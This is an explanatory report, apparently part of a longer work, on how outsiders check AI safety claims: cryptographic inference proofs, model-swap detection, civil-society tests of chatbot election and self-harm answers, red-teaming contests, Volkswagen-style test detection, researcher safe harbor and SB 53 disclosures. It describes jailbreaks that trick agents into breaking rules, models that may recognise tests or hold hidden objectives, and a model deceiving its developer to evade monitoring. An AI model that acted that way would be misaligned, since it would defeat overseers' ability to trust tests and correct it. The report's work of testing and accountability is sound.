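By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model considers most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check the random choices that chatbots normally use to vary their wording, and that a company could cut an answer short without failing the check. Solberg's company built the rival system, which covers both, but anyone can examine these criticisms because both teams published their code. Solberg acknowledges that FlashProve's proofs are much smaller and that it keeps the model's weights secret.

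Sable does not hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights completely, so the present version suits open models. Outsiders can test open models most easily themselves, but a proof would still show that a commercial service was running the model it named. A follow-up to Anthropic's system, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aims to prove whole answers from commercial services while keeping the weights secret.

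Both systems also change the model slightly. Computers normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a machine handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so both systems use versions of the models rewritten to use whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 ranked the same token as most likely as the original did at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

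These differences may have little effect on a model's abilities. Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests. But a safety result for the original may not hold for the whole-number version, so the auditor should test the whole-number version and the company should sell that one.

Each proof covers only one answer, so a company could use the audited model whenever someone asked for a proof and a cheaper one the rest of the time. To prevent this, the company could publish a hash of every answer as it sends it, and let an outsider choose later which answers it must prove. If the outsider chose 1% of them at random and each proof took 80 times as much computation as the answer, the proofs would add about 80% to the company's computation. A company that had used another model for 1,000 answers would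 have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But it would have about a 90% chance if it had done so for only ten answers, so a journalist who fears being singled out would need the right to demand proofs of the answers they receive.

A proof that a model wrote certain answers also doesn't prove that they were graded correctly. If the university publishes the questions and answers, anyone can check the grades. If the test must stay secret, someone has to prove that the scoring program ran correctly, or run it in a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues do.

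### Who is still on the list

With a zero-knowledge proof, a sceptic doesn't have to trust the chip maker. The sceptic still relies on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have studied for a long time, and on the program that checks the proofs. A mistake in that program could let a false proof through. A mistake in the program that makes the proofs is less dangerous to the sceptic, because a correct checker would reject any false proof, but the mistake could leak the company's weights.

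Anthropic took this risk seriously, partly because its model Claude helped build FlashProve. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the method is sound and hides the weights. It also released two checking programs, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one in Lean for reference. The two programs agreed on every proof in the team's tests. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

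The code is public, so a rival company or a university hostile to Anthropic could look for mistakes in it or write its own checker. The system was only a month old in early December 2026, so a sceptic would have good reason to wait until some of these outsiders had done so. Anthropic itself called the release "intermediate progress".

The company must also give everyone the same commitment to its model. If it gave the auditor one hash and the public another, each could receive a valid proof about a different model. Putting the commitment in a transparency log would make this easy to detect, which is one reason to use these logs together with cryptographic proofs.

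### A genuine result from a bad test

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can prove it fetched a weather report for New York from a particular website, but not that it is raining there. Similarly, a signed test result shows that a certain program gave a certain score to a certain model, but whether the score means anything depends on who wrote the program.

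Two graders gave the translation jailbreak very different success rates, and a TEE could have signed either one. A signature also would not show whether the company had trained its model on similar questions, whether the model had recognised the test, or whether it had a hidden objective.

The people who write the test therefore need as much scrutiny as before. This matters most between parties who see each other as opponents. Writing from Beijing, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China and the United States should build technical checks now instead of waiting until they trust each other, much as the Cold War powers used satellites and seismic monitors. But Dong expects the two sides to keep disputing where to draw red lines and where test data should come from, and wants them to design the checks together.

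### What voters did with mathematical proof

Few of the people these proofs are meant to benefit will be able to follow them. Election researchers have already faced this problem with end-to-end verifiable voting, in which each voter receives a code and can later look it up on a public list to confirm that the system recorded their vote. The code does not reveal how they voted, and anyone with the right software can check the mathematics of the count.

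Many people find such systems hard to use. In 2014 Claudia Acemyan, Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Dan Wallach published an experiment with three of them, in which participants managed to cast only 58% of their ballots. Even fewer managed to verify their votes. These were early designs, and better ones would probably be easier to use, but participants struggled with the practical steps even though they didn't have to understand a proof.

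Few voters check their votes even when the system works. Takoma Park, Maryland, used verifiable ballots in its 2009 election, and fewer than 100 of about 1,700 voters looked up their codes. That may have been enough to catch tampering. If 5% of voters check and someone alters 50 votes at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of those votes belongs to someone who checks. Similarly, a few careful users could protect everyone else from a company that swaps models, provided the company can't predict who will check and people believe them when they complain.

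Specialists make mistakes too. In 2019, after Swiss Post opened the code of its online voting system to inspection, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw that would have let an insider change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. Swiss voters could not have discovered this by checking their own codes. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members invent such systems, had to rerun its leadership election because one official had lost a key needed to decrypt the votes.

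Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 2009, when it ruled against the electronic voting machines used in the 2005 federal election. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge. Those machines offered no mathematical proof, but a proof that only cryptographers can follow would struggle to meet the same standard. No court has applied that standard to AI, and choosing a chatbot is different from electing a parliament. Still, someone who trusts neither the company nor the experts might reasonably want to be able to check AI safety claims in the same way.

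The proof lets everyone else consult experts the company didn't choose. Only people whom OpenAI invited could examine the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check a FlashProve proof, including a company's competitors and critics. A layperson still has to decide which experts to believe, as Goldman's novice does.

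## Adversarial testing by civil society, journalists and the public

A sealed audit or a cryptographic proof requires the company's cooperation, but anyone with an account can test a publicly available chatbot. Campaign groups, newspapers and university researchers now do this regularly. They ask questions that a voter or a troubled teenager might ask, grade the answers and publish the results. Because the company doesn't choose the testers, see the questions beforehand or approve the report, these tests suit people who trust neither companies nor governments. Readers still have to trust the testers, who may have aims of their own.

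### From a suspected harm to a published figure

Testers begin by choosing a harm that ordinary use could cause. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, chose to test for bad answers about voting, because the rules differ between American states and can change from one election to the next. Election offices publish the rules, so testers can look up the right answer. Answers that could harm teenagers are harder to grade because people disagree about what counts as dangerous advice.

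The next task is to write realistic scripts. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, it used 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims, which gave 400 answers per model. Keeping ordinary and adversarial questions apart makes the results easier to defend, because a company can fairly object that few voters ask leading questions.

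Testers looking for more dangerous behaviour often invent characters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN posed as people interested in committing violence and tested ten chatbots on scenarios that resembled real kinds of attack. DeepSeek's chatbot ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. One such answer proves that a chatbot can respond this way, but doesn't show how often it does.

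Posing as an ordinary user makes it harder for a company to give testers special treatment, but ordinary users may not all get the same answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* described MIT researchers who were still working out how to analyse such differences. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* compared a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. All three were inconsistent about directing voters to official information.

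Models' answers also change over time, so a single test soon goes out of date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers studying the 2024 US presidential campaign collected some 16 million answers and found that the traits chatbots associated with the candidates shifted over time.

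Careful testers show the company their findings and ask for a response before publishing. The company may point out a mistake, but it can also fix the faulty answers before anyone else sees them. Testers should therefore first save dated copies of the answers and publish a hash of those copies.

### The October 2026 test of election answers

Shortly before the US midterm elections, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good checked seven chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

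If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, Claude and Copilot together gave about 60% of all the wrong answers, and the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. A voter's risk of getting a wrong answer therefore depends mostly on which chatbot they use, so the overall average of 14% is a poor guide for any one voter.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Programmers use this interface to send questions to a model from their own software. A company's public website may add hidden instructions, web search and filters, so tests through the developer interface may produce answers that few voters see. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version.

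The strength of that reply depends on how many questions the testers asked. If they had asked 200 through each interface and found about a third of the answers wrong both times, the true error rates could still differ by about nine percentage points, so Anthropic's safeguards might help somewhat. But if Claude's website had been as accurate as ChatGPT, with one wrong answer in ten, a test of that size would almost certainly have shown it. The two sides could settle the matter by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing every answer.

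Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when experts tested five models on questions that voters might ask. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the testers judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians. The testers had used developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in an article carried by the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as public chatbots. Meta said Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. The testers replied in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that easily accessible chatbots such as Poe used Llama 2.

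Election officials from both parties took part in that test, and a journalist from the Associated Press watched, according to the agency's report in Fortune (2024). Later testers could copy this arrangement, because it lets a reader who suspects one party of bias rely on the other party's officials to object.

A second test, in October 2026, gives some support to the finding about Claude. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong congressional district for more than one address in five, the highest error rates in the test. The task was different, but two groups working separately both found Claude among the least accurate.

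### How scoring changes the result

The Washington Post's figures also show how a low error rate can mislead. In 48% of more than 3,000 voter guides, the chatbot did not name a congressional district. When it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. About 11% of all guides therefore named the wrong district, and only about 41% named the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the lowest error rates only because they usually left the district out. A test that counts only wrong answers rewards such omissions, so testers should also report missing answers.

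The choice of addresses also affects the results. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so the newspaper apparently collected roughly one guide per county. This covers the whole country but gives a thinly populated county as much weight as Los Angeles. About half of Americans live in roughly 150 counties, so the results describe a typical county better than a typical voter. Large counties also often contain several congressional districts, which may make mistakes more likely.

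A score that combines several kinds of failure can make results look worse. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported Forum AI's finding that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore seem to have failed for other reasons, such as bias or weak sources, which reasonable graders may judge differently.

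*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports sourcing and accuracy problems separately. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they had a reason to be strict. A reader who suspects they graded too strictly could give more weight to the accuracy figure, since facts are easier to check than the quality of sourcing.

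Repeated questions made one test of ChatGPT look larger than it was. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs and alcohol, 20 for each of three invented teenagers. It sent each prompt 20 times through the developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The margin of error would be about three percentage points for 1,200 unrelated questions, but it could be as much as 13 points for 60 repeated ones.

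Even at the bottom of that range, about 40% of the answers would be harmful. Bigger uncertainties are whether real teenagers ask such things in the same way and whether other people would grade the answers as CCDH did. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. It found that ChatGPT usually gave warnings but then produced detailed, personal plans for drug use, severe diets or self-injury, according to PBS News. This review gives readers who doubt CCDH's grading some confirmation of it.

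### Public red-teaming events

At a public red-teaming event, many people attack AI models at once, usually with the companies' permission. One of the first large ones took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. Eight companies supplied models, and 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with them on 21 topics, according to a 2024 report by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event. In 50-minute sessions, participants tried to make the models give false information, show bias or reveal secrets, and one student got a model to agree that nine plus ten is 21.

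The organisers held back the full results for months so that the companies could work on the flaws, and they did not publish a list of what each company fixed. Participants did not know which company's model they were attacking. The event showed that ordinary people could find faults in leading models, but it gave the public no way to check whether a particular product had become safer.

The 2024 event at DEF CON came closer to verifying a developer's claims. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers looked for places where OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not match its published documentation. Staff from the institute judged the reports, paid for the successful ones and decided how to change the documentation. These changes did not necessarily affect how the model behaved.

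In October 2024 a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia, in an exercise organised with NIST, and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. WIRED's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) revealed that NIST had never released the report on the exercise. Someone who distrusts the government would want participants at such events to keep the right to publish their own findings.

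Competitions have since grown much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. But attackers can keep trying, and most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The researchers turned the strongest attacks into a test for later models.

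People who take part in public testing events volunteer and deliberately look for weak points, so their success rate is a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter problems. Their findings are most useful for refuting claims that a system doesn't have a particular flaw.

### Evidence that outside tests change products

The best-known evidence comes from face analysis. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. The products made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. Their *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

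| Company | In the first test? | Errors in first test | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first test had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their improvement, and the higher error rates at Amazon and Kairos, suggest that publicly naming a company puts pressure on it to improve. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so both might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the named companies at random. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved more on those photographs than on other faces.

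Amazon replied that the researchers had not used the latest version of its product. Meta and Anthropic later made similar complaints about tests of their models, so outside testers should offer to repeat their tests on whichever version the company prefers.

Chatbot companies have also reacted to outside tests, sometimes within days. Amazon told The Washington Post that it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests after the newspaper contacted it. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The owner of a small website also corrected a page that had caused ChatGPT to give wrong information about a county in Georgia.

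These reactions show that companies pay attention, but a later improvement could have other causes. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for instance, describes how the company was already adding official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works to ChatGPT. A company might also correct only the answers that journalists showed it. Testers can check for this by repeating the old questions a few weeks later, along with new ones on the same subject, and seeing whether only the old ones get good answers.

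### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect official emissions tests. It switched the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a test. Regulators tested cars in laboratories under a published procedure, so Volkswagen could program the software to recognise the test conditions.

In 2013 Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid for the work. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory emissions tests. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers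 published the results in May 2014.

The council had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, and the researchers were not looking for cheating. Testing three cars did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating, since a fault in the cars might have explained the readings. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but Californian officials then repeated the tests and still found high emissions. Volkswagen did not admit that it had installed cheating software until September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

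People testing AI face a similar problem, because a company can recognise their accounts and a model may detect that it is being tested. The closest equivalent to a road test would be a collection of real conversations donated by users. Graders could check how often a chatbot gave bad advice in ordinary use, although people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

The outsiders in the Volkswagen case could show that the official results were misleading, but they needed a government to inspect the company's records or block its sales. A person who distrusts regulators could still believe the road measurements, which did not depend on any regulator's claims.

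### What outside testers can miss

Groups that campaign for stricter rules have a reason to look for alarming results, and may not publish a test that finds little wrong. Companies have the opposite bias when they publish only their best scores. In both cases, testers can counter the bias by committing to their questions and grading rules beforehand and publishing whatever they find. Newspapers have interests too. The Washington Post disclosed in its report that it has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity and that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns it.

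Outsiders usually cannot test a model before its release or see how a company uses AI internally. No newspaper could have tested the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Testers also cannot safely try everything on a product that is on sale. They can safely check whether it gives a wrong polling date, but successfully extracting instructions for a biological weapon would itself create a danger. Outside tests therefore work best for common harms that ordinary people can encounter and recognise.

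### Account bans and lawsuits

A company's terms of service may forbid the behaviour that a tester needs to try. In early 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) found that the terms of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of this research. It also reported account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other works. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

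Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers avoided sensitive subjects or delayed publication because they did not know how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it cannot show how common the problem is and leaves out anyone the risk had deterred entirely.

Companies can also sue testers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and a company might argue that a jailbreak counts. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.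 Even groups that win have to pay for lawyers, which many small groups cannot afford.

Governments can also pressure testers. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Ahmed, who lived legally in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

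### Proposals for legal protection

Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise a safe harbor to testers who act in good faith and follow published rules. It would protect them from lawsuits (a legal safe harbor) and from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbor).

| Obstacle | What the company would promise | What the promise cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits for breaking the terms of service or computer law | Not to sue, and to treat the research as authorised | Prosecutors could still bring criminal charges |
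| Suspended accounts | A transparent appeal, and reinstatement of good-faith researchers | Someone must still tell researchers from criminals |
| The company alone decides who acted in good faith | To give up sole discretion over this | Testers may have to justify themselves afterwards |
| Access programmes that favour friendly researchers | To let universities or nonprofits approve researchers | The company might pick only uncritical partners |

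In return, testers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep some findings confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But it would have held back the results of the October election tests until after polling day, and keeping wrong answers about voting secret would have protected nobody. A safe harbor for tests like these needs to allow faster publication.

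OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the protection's limits unclear. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, argue for government action in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. The scheme is voluntary, so it doesn't protect researchers from companies that haven't adopted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* adds that the Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith security research may not cover all AI research.

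CyberScoop also describes the limits of the companies' own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers publish the vulnerabilities they find, but requires them to notify the company first and coordinate the timing. These rules can help companies fix flaws safely, but sceptics will still prefer testers who did not need anyone's permission.

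### Where to report a flaw

People who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems run by companies, security bodies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. It found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even though a jailbreak for one model may work on others.

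They also consulted 49 experts and built a shared form for reporting flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, they can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

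*FLARE-AI* also recommends recording which version of a model the person used, and whether they reached it through a website, the developer interface or another company's product. These details would give both sides better evidence in disputes such as the one over Claude's election answers. Sending the report to the company and a public database at the same time would make it harder for the company to suppress.

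*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that coordination centres forward each flaw report to whoever has subscribed to a relevant tag. Meta might subscribe to the name of one of its models, and a government agency to cybersecurity. These centres would be targets for attackers because they would hold descriptions of unfixed flaws. *FLARE-AI* reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. Security researchers have tried early versions of its reporting form on real flaws they had found, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

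## Checking companies against their published commitments

Many safety claims are about what a company does, such as testing every model before release, protecting its models from theft or reporting serious incidents promptly. Nobody can check these claims by questioning a chatbot, but the largest developers now publish their promises, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies and others later report.

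### Turning a promise into a test

A company's main promises are in its safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models, the level of each that would cause concern, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

An outsider should first save a dated copy of the company's commitments, because the company may change the page later. The outsider should then find promises that include both a trigger and an action, such as "if a model can find serious software flaws unaided, we will restrict who may use it". When the company releases a model, the outsider reads the accompanying report to see whether the model met the trigger and whether the company took the action. If the report doesn't mention the action, the outsider should ask the company before accusing it of breaking its promise,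 since it may have acted without saying so.

Checking a company against its published commitments needs no special access, and any reader can repeat the check with the same documents. However, it mostly tests whether the company's documents agree with one another, so a company that described its conduct falsely but consistently would pass. To catch that, outsiders need evidence the company doesn't control, from independent testers, people affected by an incident, court papers or employees.

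### What California and New York make companies disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, turned these voluntary promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and produce other documents, many of which the public never sees.

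| Document | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; any important change within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| Report on each new model, including risk tests and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of release | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Officials |
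| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Officials |
| Warnings from employees to the Attorney General | No deadline | Officials |
| State summaries of incidents and employee warnings, without names | Yearly from January 2027 | The legislature and governor, and probably the public |

Companies can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

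The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack, which METR helped to reconstruct, meets this definition.

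New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The policy-tracking site PolicyRisk says that period starts when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. Incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks will be confidential, as in California. But according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the state must publish a list of large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, so outsiders will be able to see which ones have not.

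New York officials will therefore hear about incidents sooner, but the public may not. People who distrust officials benefit mainly from the published frameworks and model reports. Enforcement also depends on officials, because only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state is required to review only the reports that companies submit.

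### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI announced that it was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but activated the associated safeguards anyway.

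Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project compared the release with OpenAI's framework. The framework called for special safeguards at this level of cyber risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

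OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, and the company was confident it had complied with the law.

One critic, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that he did not find the wording ambiguous. Another, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of independent work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used substitute tests.

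With only two public documents, an outside group could raise a serious question but not settle it. If OpenAI had clarified the framework before the release, critics could have judged the model against the revised wording. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the report on the model, so a sceptic may reasonably suspect that it interpreted the rule to fit the release.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the cover of the court complaint cited state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

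The same critics also questioned the risk level of the internal model involved in that attack. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who both thought the model seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber risk. Calvin noted that the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until it could strengthen security. Pausing work slows development, so this is some evidence that the framework affects what OpenAI does. But OpenAI itself decided when a model had reached the threshold, and its announcement about Astra didn't make clear whether the earlier model had reached it too.

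### Vague promises and rewritten ones

According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore protect itself by promising very little. If the maker of the painkiller chatbot promises that outsiders will test every version for two weeks before release, anyone can point to a version that outsiders tested for only three days. If it promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate", almost nothing would count as a breach. Fining companies for breaking promises, or auditing their compliance as Illinois will, gives them a reason to choose the vaguer wording unless the law also requires specific promises.

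Companies can also change their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company may sincerely conclude that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead, but a reader who trusted the company because of its original pledge has lost the reason for that trust.

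SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new framework and a justification for them within 30 days. Saved copies let outsiders see what the company removed and when. A company that drops a limit months before any model approaches it may have changed its mind, but if it drops the limit in the same week that a model crosses it, sceptics have good reason to think the company would never have kept to it.

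### What a company scorecard measures

Few readers will compare dozens of documents themselves, so some rely on scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each area, using their own judgment to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

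Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives grades for each area:

| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
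| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Existential safety (preventing human extinction or permanent loss of control) | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |

All three companies did better on average in the last three areas, which depend heavily on policies and disclosure, than in the first three. Anthropic averaged a B in the last three and a C in the first three. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more, without making its models safer. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

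The reviewers did look beyond the documents in places. They complained that safety frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of the company's limits to decisions about releasing models. They also wanted OpenAI's leaders to give up the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, one of the internal bodies whose judgement OpenAI had cited in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

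The institute is a campaign group, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose lawyer had accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own plan. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot check whether any reviewer was unusually harsh. But one reviewer would have had trouble putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI single-handedly. If the other six had rated the two companies equally, the seventh would have had to rate Anthropic about 2.7 points higher, roughly the difference between an A and a D+. All seven could still share a bias, which averaging would not remove.

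### Anthropic's October report and the false murder tip

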